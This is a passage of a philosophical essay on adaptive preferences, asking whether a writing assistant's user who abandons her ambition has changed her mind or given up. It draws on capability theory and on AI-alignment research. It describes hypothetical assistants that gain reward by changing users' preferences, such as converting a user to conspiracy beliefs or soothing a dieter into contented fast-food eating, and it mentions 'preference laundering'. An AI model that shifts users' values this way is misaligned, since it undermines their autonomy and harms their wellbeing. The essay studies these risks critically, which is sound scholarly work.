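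She might instead reflect less. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) considers future assistants that predict what people would like, such as a dish at a new restaurant, and act on their behalf. A user who gets what she would probably have chosen has little occasion to ask whether she wants to be someone who chooses it. She might then come to resemble Frankfurt's wanton and have no endorsement for the assistant to distort.

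### Reflecting from somewhere

A defender of endorsement can reply that everyone reflects using standards shaped by outside influence. Ana's standards in January came from a teacher. In the history where she changed her mind, the standards by which she rejected them in March came largely from her job. If outside influence disqualified a standard, nobody would ever have endorsed anything.

This is a good reply to anyone who objects to influence as such, but the worry about Ana is narrower. In the history where she gave up, the same run of discouragement and smooth drafts may have produced both her ranking and the standard she judges it by. In the history where she changed her mind, she tested her teacher's ideal against what her colleagues needed from a report. That standard also had a history, but it was separate from the history of her ranking, so she could have found that her ranking failed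 to meet it.

A defender can also reply that adaptation seldom changes everything at once. Ana might lose her wish to write in her own voice by April, yet still admire a personal voice in her colleagues' reports and encourage beginners to develop one. A check for coherence can find these remaining attitudes, as these invented answers illustrate.

| | Changed her mind | Gave up; only her goals adapted | Gave up; her standards adapted too |
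|---|---|---|---|
| Her first goal | Speed | Speed | Speed |
| What makes a colleague's report good | It is clear and on time | You can hear who wrote it | It is clear and on time |
| What a new colleague should practise | Getting to the point | Finding a voice | Getting to the point |
| Do her answers fit together? | Yes | No | Yes |

The check can reveal partial adaptation, but it can also make an honest change of mind look suspect. Someone who decides that reports don't need a voice may go on praising the voice in her colleagues' reports for months, because she hasn't yet thought through what follows from her decision. A clash between her decision and her praise is a reason to look further into how her goals changed, but it doesn't prove that she gave up.

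The coherence test cannot expose complete adaptation. According to Colburn, the philosopher David Zimmerman complained that Bovens wrongly focuses on the content of preferences and so ignores some important variants of adaptation. Bovens does consider a fox who goes off juicy fruits in general after a few disappointments. He would count this fox's change as genuine if it lasted after someone lowered the vine. The test therefore favours the fox whose distaste has spread to the most fruits.

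Bovens himself noticed this tension when discussing nudges, ways of presenting options that steer people's choices, such as putting the healthy food first in a cafeteria. The nudge helps a dieter who lacks willpower do what she already wants overall. A contented glutton doesn't want to eat healthily. If repeated nudges slowly turned him into someone who did, his wants would be coherent again, but through a process he never chose. Bovens is comfortable with unchosen changes in cases like the dieter's but "slightly nervous" about them in cases like the glutton's. Ana is closer to the glutton, because in January she wanted, on the whole, to struggle with her own sentences, and the assistant's ready-made paragraphs led her away from that.

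If her adaptation is complete, she endorses her ranking, her reasons support it, and she admires in other people's reports only what she wants in her own. Someone who thinks only endorsement matters can then say that we have missed nothing, because the preference really has become hers. This view is consistent, but it oddly implies that the more thoroughly discouragement changed her, the less there is to object to. Yet we would have missed that she stopped because she lost confidence, and that she may have been wrong about what she could do. Neither fact would show in anything she now wants or approves of, though the second might show if she wrote a few pages alone.

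## The view that what the person has lost decides

If Ana has adapted completely, her present wants won't show that anything went wrong. We can still ask what she is now able to do, and whether her life lacks something important. Some philosophers and economists judge whether a changed preference is suspect by what it leads a person to give up, even if she endorses the preference.

### Contentment as evidence

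Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen agrees that happiness is worth having, but denies that it is enough for the man to be doing well, since his standard of living also depends on what his life is like.

Sen supported this with figures that Begon (2015) repeats in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*. In India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, widows were more often malnourished than widowers, but only 2.5% of the widows called their health ill or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. A government that sent doctors to the least satisfied people would have treated the men first.

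Sen also distinguishes being happy from valuing something. Someone can say without contradiction that she still values a thing, doesn't have it, and has learned to be happy without it. If Ana said this about her voice, her rating of 6.3 would be sincere, but it would not show how much she thought she had lost. Sen doesn't think wanting a thing makes it valuable, either. People usually want things because they value them, and "because I want it" would be an odd answer to the question of why a thing is worth having.

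Satisfaction can even rise while a person gets less of what she ranks highest. Suppose a woman would get 5 points of enjoyment from good meals this year and 3 from poor ones. Next year she is easier to please, and would get 9 and 7. If she eats well this year and badly next year, her enjoyment rises from 5 to 7, although in both years she would rather eat well. Sen describes the opposite case, in which someone's ranking of goods never changes but she comes to enjoy everything less, so she ends up with better goods and less pleasure.

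These arguments show that contentment cannot settle whether someone lives well, but not that Ana lives badly. We can see that Sen's man is ill without asking how he feels about it, but Ana has a job, and her reports are good. To say that she is deprived, we need an account of what people need.

### What people are able to do and be

Sen and Nussbaum give that account in terms of capabilities. Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, describes these as what people are "actually able to do and to be". A capability is a real opportunity, and people can have one without using it. Begon mentions a celibate monk who sees the value of having the opportunity for sexual satisfaction but chooses not to use it.

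Ana still has the capability to write in her own voice if she could write a good essay alone on a free weekend, whether or not she ever does or would miss being able to. She could have kept or lost this capability in either of her histories. The Ana who changed her mind may also have stopped practising, and her skill may have weakened as much as that of the Ana who gave up. She would then have lost the same capability, even though she had good reasons for dropping her old goal and still endorses the change.

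Some lost capabilities, such as being able to juggle, don't matter. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, therefore relies on a list of central capabilities, which includes bodily health, bodily integrity, emotional attachments, practical reason, and the use of imagination and thought. She argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. For her, an adjustment is a problem only if it leaves someone preferring to go without something they should have. She doesn't object when people give up impossible wishes, such as the wish to fly, even if they do so unconsciously.

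In support, Nussbaum cites videos that an Indian organisation of self-employed women made to show women their options. Most of us would call it progress if viewers came to want more independence, but not if the videos had taught them to hide in the house all day, so our approval must depend on a view about which wants are good. Nussbaum concludes that when a society decides what everyone should have, a habitual preference for going without one of those things should not count, but an equally habitual preference for having it should.

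By this standard, it doesn't matter that Ana got her January ambition from a teacher, or that her June ranking may have come from months of pasting in paragraphs. If writing in her own voice is a central capability, her old wish for it counts and her new indifference doesn't. Otherwise, either preference is acceptable.

#### Khader's three conditions

The philosopher Serene Khader gave more weight to a person's circumstances in a 2011 book. According to a review of it, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she calls a preference adaptive if:

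1. it is inconsistent with basic flourishing;
2. the person formed it under conditions that do not support basic flourishing; and
3. we believe she might be persuaded to change it by examining it and by experiencing better conditions.

Unlike Elster, Khader does not think such preferences have to be irrational or unconscious. She writes mainly about poor and oppressed women in the global South, whose circumstances are very different from Ana's. People can flourish without a distinctive prose style, and an office with weekly deadlines is not a deprived environment. So even if Ana gave up in despair, her new ranking would probably not be adaptive in Khader's sense.

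In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes another passage of the book, where the last condition is that the person would not have formed the preference under better circumstances. The two wordings can give different results. Suppose a patient teacher could have kept Ana writing in February, but by June no teacher could revive her interest. Her preference then meets the condition Robeyns quotes but not the one about persuasion. The wording about persuasion is easier to check, since someone could find Ana a teacher. But like the test of endorsement, it doesn't count the most complete adaptations as adaptive preferences.

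Both wordings also depend on what people would want under good conditions. *Beyond Adaptive Preferences* (2021) questions the common assumption that people naturally move towards flourishing unless something imposed on them stops them. Even with a free week and an encouraging teacher, Ana might take the ready-made paragraph because it is easier. Khader's account would then give no reason to call her preference adaptive, whatever she had lost.

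### A basic good or one project among many

Whether Ana has lost anything basic depends on which ability has faded. Three abilities that a user of an assistant might lose could each fall under an item on Nussbaum's list.

| What might fade | Central capability | She still has it if | She has lost it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in her own voice | Imagination and thought | She can express herself in other ways that matter to her | Writing was her only real means of expressing herself |
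| Judging for herself | Practical reason | She can tell when a draft is wrong and say why | She cannot assess a draft or a decision without asking the assistant |
| Keeping close friends | Emotional attachments | She sees fewer people but has some she can turn to | She has nobody to turn to |

Writing in one's own voice looks more like a project than a basic good. Many people live well without trying it, and Ana can use her imagination in conversation, in the garden or at the piano. Judging for oneself is much more plausibly a basic good, because people need practical reason to use any other capability. Close friendship is too, although someone can let one friendship lapse without losing the capability for friendship.

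These abilities may not be so separate in practice. Some people find out what they think by struggling to write it down. If Ana is one of them, no longer writing her own sentences could gradually weaken her judgement about the subjects of her reports. Her loss would then be basic because of what writing did for her thinking.

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (August 2026), Keyun Ruan applies capabilities to AI. Ruan defines a system's value as the difference it makes to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with a credible alternative. That value includes the capacity to revise one's own ends. Ruan also proposes minimum standards, including freedom from manipulation and a real possibility of leaving, and says extra convenience does not automatically make up for falling below them. Faster reports might therefore compensate Ana for losing her style, but not for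 losing the ability to reconsider what she wants.

Ruan argues that the more a system can influence what people want, the less their engagement or purchases show that it benefits them. Ruan would hold such systems to stricter requirements, including that people endorse the results on reflection, that the changes are reversible, and that someone measures well-being independently. The paper is theoretical and leaves the exact standards for the public and professionals to decide, so it does not settle whether a writer's voice is basic, but it helps identify where a loss might come from. Ruan compares two firms that use the same AI system to halve the hours needed for each unit of output. One quickly dismisses workers and makes the remaining workers' jobs more intense, while the other shortens working time and lets its workers help redesign their jobs. Similarly, Ana might keep her voice at a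 company that left time for drafting without the assistant, and lose it with the same assistant at a company that cut every deadline in half.

#### Losses that the list misses

Suppose the Ana who gave up can still write well alone but doesn't believe it. She has every capability she had in January. Robeyns describes the general difficulty that someone may have access to a capability but think it is closed to her, and a theorist who looks only at capabilities will then treat her decision not to use it as a free choice to be respected. On the capability view, Ana has lost nothing, although her discouragement and false belief look bad to anyone who cares about her history.

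Robeyns cites evidence that past disadvantage can affect choices in this way. Tania Burchardt studied people in Britain born in 1970 and found that past deprivation and inequality strongly influenced whether those who could stay in full-time education at 16 did so. It is unclear how common such adaptation is. Robeyns also quotes David Clark, who found only limited support for it in research on development.

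A list of central capabilities can also change as people adapt. Begon thinks the list depends on what people can reasonably expect at a given time, so the sixteenth century's would differ from ours. This makes sense for medicine, because nobody then could have been entitled to antibiotics. But if almost everyone came to write with an assistant, people might stop expecting anyone to write well alone, and that ability would never be listed. Begon can reply that people's rejection of an opportunity is reliable only if they have had that opportunity. This would exclude the views of anyone who had never had a real chance to write unaided, but eventually there might be nobody left to consult.

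### The charge of paternalism

A capability theorist who tells Ana, a contented adult, that she has lost something basic may be implying that she doesn't know what is good for her. This is most awkward if Ana changed her mind, because she may already have considered the loss and accepted it.

Begon replies that most capability theorists want people to have opportunities and would not force anyone to use them. An assistant could offer to comment on Ana's draft instead of replacing it, and leave the choice to her. This works well for opportunities that last whether or not people use them, such as the right to vote. But skills often need practice. If Ana must write alone regularly to keep the ability to do so, respecting her choice not to may mean letting her lose it.

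Khader replies that outsiders and the people concerned should work out together what flourishing requires. The outsiders begin with a vague and minimal idea of it, ask how the suspect preference affects a person's life, and look for a remedy with her only if the conversation confirms their worry. Someone who did this with Ana might learn that she doesn't miss her voice but worries that she no longer checks the figures in her reports. Khader admits that some people may not want to flourish even after such a discussion, and that these cases are difficult for her.

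Begon adds that a preference can be unreliable in two ways. It may be a poor guide to the person's own interests, or to what people are owed. Someone with Stockholm syndrome, who grows fond of a kidnapper, has a preference that is unreliable in both ways. The fox might be better off if he wanted the grapes and could reach them, but nobody owes him any. A malnourished widow may be rational to put her children's meals before her own, especially if they will look after her later. Her preference is then a good guide to her interests in a terrible situation, but it doesn't justify giving widows less food or medical care.

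This lets Begon set aside the widow's preference when deciding what people are owed, without calling her irrational. In Ana's case, it supports Breakey's point that her endorsement is no reason to train an assistant for everyone on her tastes. It also means that although Ana might be happier if she wanted her own voice and found it, she, like the fox, may have no claim on anyone to provide it.

### Mistaking an unfamiliar life for resignation

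The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raised a more serious objection in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). As Begon explains it, the theory implies that if a disabled person lacks one of the central capabilities, her life cannot be as good as a similar life without the disability. If she says she prefers her life as it is, her preference must be adaptive, and the theorist has a reason to ignore her. Theorists would then be discounting the people who know most about living with a disability.

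Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's comparison with other judgements that once passed for common sense. In the 1950s most people thought it obviously worse to be gay than straight, and in the 1200s Europeans probably thought it obviously worse to be female than male. Barnes defends the view that a disability makes someone different but not, by itself, worse off, which she calls the "mere-difference" view in her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*.

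People could make a similar mistake about users of assistants. A man with dyslexia who used to avoid writing anything longer than a text message might now dictate his ideas to an assistant, argue with it about the drafts and publish a newsletter. A novelist who loves struggling with sentences might conclude that he has settled for a substitute. He could reply that she has never tried writing his way, and that he could hardly have written hers.

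Khader also warns against seeing adaptation where there is none, and the review describes three ways this can happen. First, outsiders may read a choice as a person's real preference when she is only making the best of limited options. If Ana's manager now allows two hours for a report that used to take a day, her use of the assistant may reflect the schedule rather than her values. Second, outsiders may overlook a trade-off. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused her husband. In a far milder case, Ana may have stopped struggling with sentences so that she can spend her evenings with friends. Third, outsiders may mistake a different way of living for a deprived one, as the novelist does.

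Begon thinks that Barnes reads Nussbaum's list too narrowly, because people can have the use of their senses without having all five. Barnes herself quotes Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and told sighted readers that they "do not realise how many things are tangible". For Begon, people who are deaf or blind have the central capabilities, except where society shuts them out of education, work or public life. Conditions such as chronic pain are different, because better social arrangements cannot fully remove the loss they cause. Even then, Begon says, few people who have adapted to constant pain would deny that freedom from pain is valuable.

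This is a good defence of the capability view against Barnes, but it makes the view less useful for judging Ana's case. If people can use their imagination and thought in many ways, it is hard to show that Ana lost the capability when she gave up one of them. We could detect her loss with a narrow list, but using one would insult the man with dyslexia. If we use a broad list out of respect for him, we will probably find nothing wrong with Ana unless her judgement or her friendships have suffered too.

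Ana also differs from the disabled people whom Barnes defends. Outsiders who doubt them are usually comparing their lives with a life the outsiders know better. Ana in January would have objected most to her June priorities, and she knew what she wanted from writing. But she had never worked with an assistant for months, so she too could have mistaken an unfamiliar way of writing for a poor one.

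### Whether the label explains anything

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that the category of adaptive preferences explains nothing that other theories of value cannot. Ana's case gives this some support. If a good life is a pleasant one, she is better off in June as long as she really feels better, whether or not she adapted. If what matters is getting what one would want with full information, we ask whether she would still want her own voice if she knew what another ten weeks of practice could achieve. If central capabilities matter, we ask whether she has lost any. We can apply each of these tests without deciding whether her preference is adaptive, and if she has lost nothing by any of them, calling the preference adaptive does not mean she has lost something.

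Khader accepts that a person can choose rationally on the basis of an adaptive preference, and says that outsiders should then change her conditions rather than her preference. The reviewer of Khader's book also questions why we should call such a preference adaptive when the person is simply choosing under bad conditions.

Elster could answer that Ana lost autonomy, which matters even if her life is otherwise no worse. But then the problem is her lack of autonomy, and people can lack autonomy without having adapted to anything. For example, the filmgoer who wants ice cream because of frames hidden in the film has plenty of options and no frustration to escape.

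Calling Ana's preference adaptive is then only a claim about its cause. If the claim is right, her preference came from her belief about what she could do, and it may still depend on that belief. We would have some reason to expect her ranking to change if she discovered that she could write well alone, and to think that practice would help her more than an argument about the value of essays. But we would not know whether she is worse off. She could have changed her mind for excellent reasons and still lost an ability she needs, or adapted and been better off without an ambition that was making her miserable.

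## Whether the earlier or the later goals should count

Ana in January and Ana in June could both reflect carefully, know what practice would achieve, and still disagree. In January she thinks a voice of her own is worth evenings of slow practice, but in June she would rather have the evenings free. Suppose for simplicity that she cares only about voice and speed, and can have only one of them. She can keep practising to gain a voice, or use the assistant's drafts to write faster.

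| | Value of voice | Value of speed | Score for practising | Score for using the drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana in January | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ana in June | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

In both January and June, Ana prefers the course that fits the weight she gives her goals at the time. It is no use telling her in January that she will be glad of the drafts by June, because she will be glad only once those weights have changed. In June she can likewise dismiss her January objections because they depend on her old weights.

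An assistant that advises Ana has to take some position on whether her earlier or later goals should count. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem for personalised advisers, which would help people live by their own values rather than values built into the adviser. Such an adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever values she holds now. The first policy may keep her from growing, and the second may go along with every lapse.

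### Systems that can change the goals they serve

Most methods of training AI systems to serve people's preferences assume that those preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, at each step a person has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action affects both the world and the person's next θ. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that someone in state θ places on an action a that takes the world from s to s′. To add up these values over time, one must decide which θ to use at each step.

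One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would become a believer if a system showed him some. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences, and each later exposure is worth 100 by his new ones. If the system scores every step by the preferences Bob has at that step and plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

Ana's numbers can produce the same result. Suppose practice gives her only half the voice she wants, and so scores 2.5 points a month. Suppose also that three months of drafts would switch her to her June weights. Over three months, practising scores 7.5 and the drafts score 6. Over six months, practising scores 15 and the drafts score 21, because she values them at 5 a month once she has changed. A system that plans further ahead therefore has more to gain from changing her. Short-term planning is not safe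 either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks at once but later loses the user's trust.

They also observe that the same numbers can describe influence that looks welcome. If the system had introduced Bob to opera, which he expected to hate, few people would object. The formal structure alone may not be enough to determine which preferences should count.

### Four answers and a case against each

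Holding to a user's earlier goals may not protect them from a system that changes people to suit itself. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would come to hate the life if he took it up. An assistant that serves his original ambition would talk him into poetry and keep him at it, however miserable he became. It would also change his preferences in the process, even though ignoring any new preferences was supposed to remove the incentive to influence them.

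One reason to count the later goals is that the person may have learned something. But the assistant may also have changed what satisfies her. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her eventual satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she might have been equally satisfied eating healthily. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes the same problem for governments that steer people's choices, since people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that when a choice changes someone's life, asking whether it leaves her better off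 by her own judgment may give no single answer, since she might be happy either way.

Perhaps an assistant should do only what both the earlier and the later person would accept. Carroll and colleagues propose a strict version, in which the person must, in every state they could reach, judge the system's policy at least as good as having no system. For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies, but Ana has another option. Suppose that without the assistant she would practise alone, and that an assistant which only commented on her drafts would give her the full voice and half the speed. Commenting would score 6 by her January weights and 3.5 by her June weights, against 5 and 1 for working alone, so she would accept it in both months. But the rule still forbids finished drafts in June, even though she would then score them higher, at 5. If she dropped her old ambition for excellent reasons, it seems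 wrong that it should still prevent her from getting finished drafts.

The remaining answer is to ask someone who has lived with both alternatives, as Elster's idea of informed preferences suggests. An example in L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) makes this look less promising. You have one chance to become a vampire, and all your friends and relatives, who have already done it, tell you it is amazing. They are better informed than you because they have been both human and vampire, but they are judging with the preferences of vampires.

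Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without it and changes you as a person, for example by replacing your core preferences. Her main real-life example is becoming a parent. Anyone who has lived both with and without children has a parent's preferences, so deferring to people who know both lives amounts to siding with the later goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, critics reply that people can learn a good deal beforehand, for instance by caring for a much younger sibling. Paul answers that someone who had learned enough that way would not find parenthood transformative.

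Using a writing assistant for months is a milder change than becoming a parent, and no single pasted paragraph transforms anyone. But Ana's change could be gradual, like love as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, which builds up through steps that are each too small to count, from a smile to coffee to dinner. Ana also falls short as a judge because she has not tried what she gave up. By June she has worked alone and with the assistant, but she has never written in the voice she hoped for. A better judge would be a writer who found her own voice, used an assistant for a year, and then worked alone again for a year, though two such writers might still disagree.

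According to the review of *Transformative Experience* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Paul's solution is to choose partly for the value of discovering what the new life is like. This could help Ana decide in January whether to try an assistant, but it wouldn't settle which goals the assistant should serve in June.

#### Averaging over time

Pettigrew has suggested a compromise in which people weigh the values of their past, present and future selves and add them up. If Ana's two sets of weights count equally, the drafts score 7 and practising scores 6. Practising scores higher if her January weights count for more than four-sevenths of the total. Someone must therefore choose how much each self counts, and in this case a small change in that choice can reverse the result.

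The sum also assumes that a point in January means the same as a point in June. If Ana cared about everything twice as much in January, her January scores should be doubled, and practising would win by 11 to 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul doubts whether people can make such comparisons. She also objects that the method treats a person's future self as somebody else.

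### Limits on how goals may change

Later work has moved from choosing between sets of goals to limiting how a system may change a person's goals. Kanwal and Tran reject the rule that all selves must agree, because in practice following it would often mean doing nothing. They keep the idea that an AI system's actions affect what a person wants next, and add that preferences come in layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Ana's urge to paste in a paragraph is a short-term want, while her wish to be a writer who struggles with her own sentences is a long-term commitment.

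Their model also separates what a system does from how designers arrange the interaction, such as whether a suggestion appears as a finished paragraph or a margin note. Both the system's actions and the design can change what a person wants. The system should try to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while meeting five conditions.

| Condition | What it asks of the system | Does it catch the Ana who gave up? |
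|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep lasting conflict between her layers of preference low | No, because giving up ends the conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | Bring about a course of events that she accepts at the end | Not if her standards have adapted too |
| Bounded influence | Don't move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone | It depends on the comparison |
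| Epistemic integrity | Don't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate | Yes, if the assistant led her to underrate her ability |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open when it is unclear what she wants | Yes, if she is losing the ability to write alone |

The endorsement condition applies only to the person's final state, so the result can depend on when it is checked. Suppose that in February, partway through giving up, Ana valued voice at 4 and speed at 3. She would have preferred to practise, and a check then would have found that she regretted relying on the drafts. By June the drafts score 5 and practising scores 1, so she has nothing to regret. The condition therefore becomes easier to meet the longer an adaptation continues. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period of time. This would take February's regret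 into account, but it might also count against Ana if she changed her mind for good reasons in March.

Inner coherence can even favour adaptation, because it adds up conflict over time. Suppose Ana's layers conflict by 3 points a month for as long as she keeps struggling, which comes to 18 over six months. If she gives up and the monthly conflict is instead 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, the total is 9.

Bounded influence looks more useful, but it requires a baseline. Without an assistant, Ana might have kept her ambition, or she might have tired of it anyway. Kanwal and Tran allow different baselines for different settings, such as a human tutor in education. They admit that comparing a system against no intervention is not enough when someone's preferences were already on a harmful path. Their formula also misses some influence because it compares averages over possible futures. If an assistant made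 Ana equally likely to gain or lose 2 points of interest in her own voice, the average would stay the same and the formula would show no influence.

The last two conditions do better because they don't rely on her approval. If Ana wrongly concluded from the assistant's drafts that she could never write well, her belief became less accurate, whatever she thinks of the result. But if she had always held that false belief, a system would still meet the epistemic condition, because the condition only requires the system not to make her errors worse. The framework also leaves open how to measure any of this and where to set the limits.

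Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, apply similar ideas to simulated populations and concentrate on the opposite danger, that assistants will hold people to values they would otherwise outgrow. Write V for a user's values and M for the assistant's estimate of them. At each step,

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t),

so the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way toward the user's current values. The assistant's influence also moves the user by α(M − V), toward the estimate. If Ana now values her voice at 3 but the assistant's estimate is still 5, an α of 0.2 pulls her up by 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the estimate comes down only to 4.8.

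The user's surroundings also pull her toward the values that suit them. If those surroundings change at a steady rate, and leaving aside the influence of other people, the equations imply that she trails 1 + α/λ times as far behind as she would without the assistant, or three times as far in this example. She may still keep using the assistant, because in the model her use depends on how well it matches her, not on whether either of them suits her surroundings. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They suggest weakening the assistant's pull and updating its estimate faster when a user falls behind.

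An assistant like this might have protected the Ana who gave up by reminding her each week of what she wanted in January. But in the model, a closer fit with one's surroundings is a gain, so if Ana's office rewards only speed, losing interest in her voice looks like successful learning. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social pressure can be a moral necessity, so their remedy for outdated values shouldn't be read as a remedy for adaptation.

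### Reasoning with the adviser

Lang thinks an adviser should reason with the user about which changes are genuine, rather than automatically hold on to old values or follow new ones. He imagines an adviser that keeps two revisable models, one of the user as she is and one of the person she hopes to become, and gives advice meant to bring her closer to the second. In one example, a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish a host has offered. The adviser reminds him of his ideal, and he replies that the ideal isn't his.

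When a user says he doesn't hold a value that the adviser attributes to him, the adviser may have misunderstood him from the start, he may really have changed, or he may still hold the value but disown it because he finds it hard to live up to. To find out which, the adviser confronts him with any gaps between the values he states, the person he hopes to be, and how he behaves. Both sides must give reasons. Lang expects people's values to stay the same unless something has happened, and would ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. The user has to defend only the claim that he now holds the new value, not the value itself. If the matter stays unclear, the adviser leaves its models of him as they are.

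The adviser might ask Ana what happened in February and whether other goals had seemed too hard before she achieved them. If Ana changed her mind, she could talk about her teacher and her colleagues, but if she gave up, she might say that it felt hopeless. Lang is rightly suspicious when people move from finding an ideal hard to deciding that it is too demanding.

His signs of a genuine change work less well for Ana. He suggests that a sense of having betrayed oneself points to weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old value points to real revision. Ana was annoyed with herself in February, which fits weakness of will, but by June her old ambition felt foreign to her, which fits revision. Adaptation can begin as weakness of will and end as revision, and none of his three explanations separately covers a value that someone has truly lost for a bad reason. The adviser would have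 to ask Ana early, while the change still bothered her.

The assistant would also have to notice that the user's preferences had changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models six months of conversation history with simulated users whose preferences changed after life events. The users mentioned the events without stating their new preferences. When the models answered wrongly, all 25 picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing, though the researchers had kept only questions that several models failed without the history. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. Current assistants may therefore rely on an outdated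 preference by mistake and challenge a user who has simply moved on.

#### Whether the assistant that caused the change can judge it

If the assistant's own drafts discouraged Ana, it seems unlikely to examine the result impartially. Lang calls a version of this worry the Interference Problem. A user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she does may accept a false description of herself and then change to fit it. He would let users choose how strongly their adviser may influence them, with a cautious setting as the default, and points out that friends and advertisers already influence us.

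That reply is weaker for someone who has already adapted, since she chooses the setting with her adapted preferences. The assistant may also write her reports, keep the record of what she used to want, and decide which parts of it to bring up, which a friend usually doesn't do. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system shapes people's wishes toward its own objectives while appearing to serve them.

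Even an adviser with no such objective could affect the answer by asking. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with a model as a thinking partner shifted people's value priorities about as much as interventions designed to do so, although the model named no values and argued for nothing. The shift had receded by the next task, which is reassuring about lasting harm. But the shift was strongest while people were forming their judgements, as Ana would be when answering. The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots shifted people's moral judgements in a chosen direction, and the shifts persisted for 14 days.

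Developers who try to prevent such influence may also prevent the questions Lang wants asked. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well assistants support their users' agency, and its scoring guide deducts points when an assistant uses unrequested counterarguments to steer a user away from a stated value. If Ana says in June that speed matters most, an assistant could lose points under this rule for arguing for her January ambition, but not for simply agreeing with her. Asking her what changed is safer than arguing, but a question about the drafts she abandoned in February suggests that abandoning them needs explaining.

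A separate adviser could ask instead, preferably one that didn't help write her drafts and whose developers gain nothing from her continued use. Ana could give it her own record of the spring. It might still influence her, but it would be less likely to share the first assistant's preference for smooth prose. That advantage could disappear if both systems came from the same developer or had learned from the ratings of the same contented users.

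## What studies of assistant users have found

To detect a change like Ana's in real people, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and ask them repeatedly how content they are, what they want from their writing, and whether they endorse those goals. Nobody seems to have measured all three. Some researchers have analysed very large numbers of conversations without following anyone, and others have followed people for up to four weeks but asked about something other than their goals.

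### Judgements handed over to an assistant

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closest to asking whether users' values remain their own. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are out of line with those values. By values they mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, rather than passing preferences.

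In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She thinks the forest matters, but while talking to an assistant she comes under pressure, without noticing, to put economic needs first. Her judgement is then inauthentic. It would be just as inauthentic if she cared most about the economy and the assistant had pushed her toward protecting the forest.

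A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. A conversation has severe potential to distort value judgements if, for instance, the user says she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common kind, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements and actions was less common, though each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind was found in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development.

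The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message the assistant had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of distorted actions in 0.018%, and of distorted value judgements in none. They point out that people can lose touch with their values for years without noticing, and that those who do notice may never go back and tell the assistant.

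Ana's conversations would probably not be flagged in either history. Under the researchers' scheme, help with low-stakes or technical tasks has no potential to distort actions, and tidying up a report looks like such a task. Sharma and colleagues also say that losing a skill is not disempowering in itself. They compare it to people forgetting how to navigate by the stars now that they have GPS. The loss matters only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, sense what she values, or act on those values. In January, writing alone was arguably such a skill for Ana, because she valued having her own voice, but by June it may not have been. Whether the loss matters in her case depends on which month's values we use, and a single conversation can show us one month at most.

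### What users approve of

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when the transcript showed that a user had actually made an inauthentic judgement or acted against her values.

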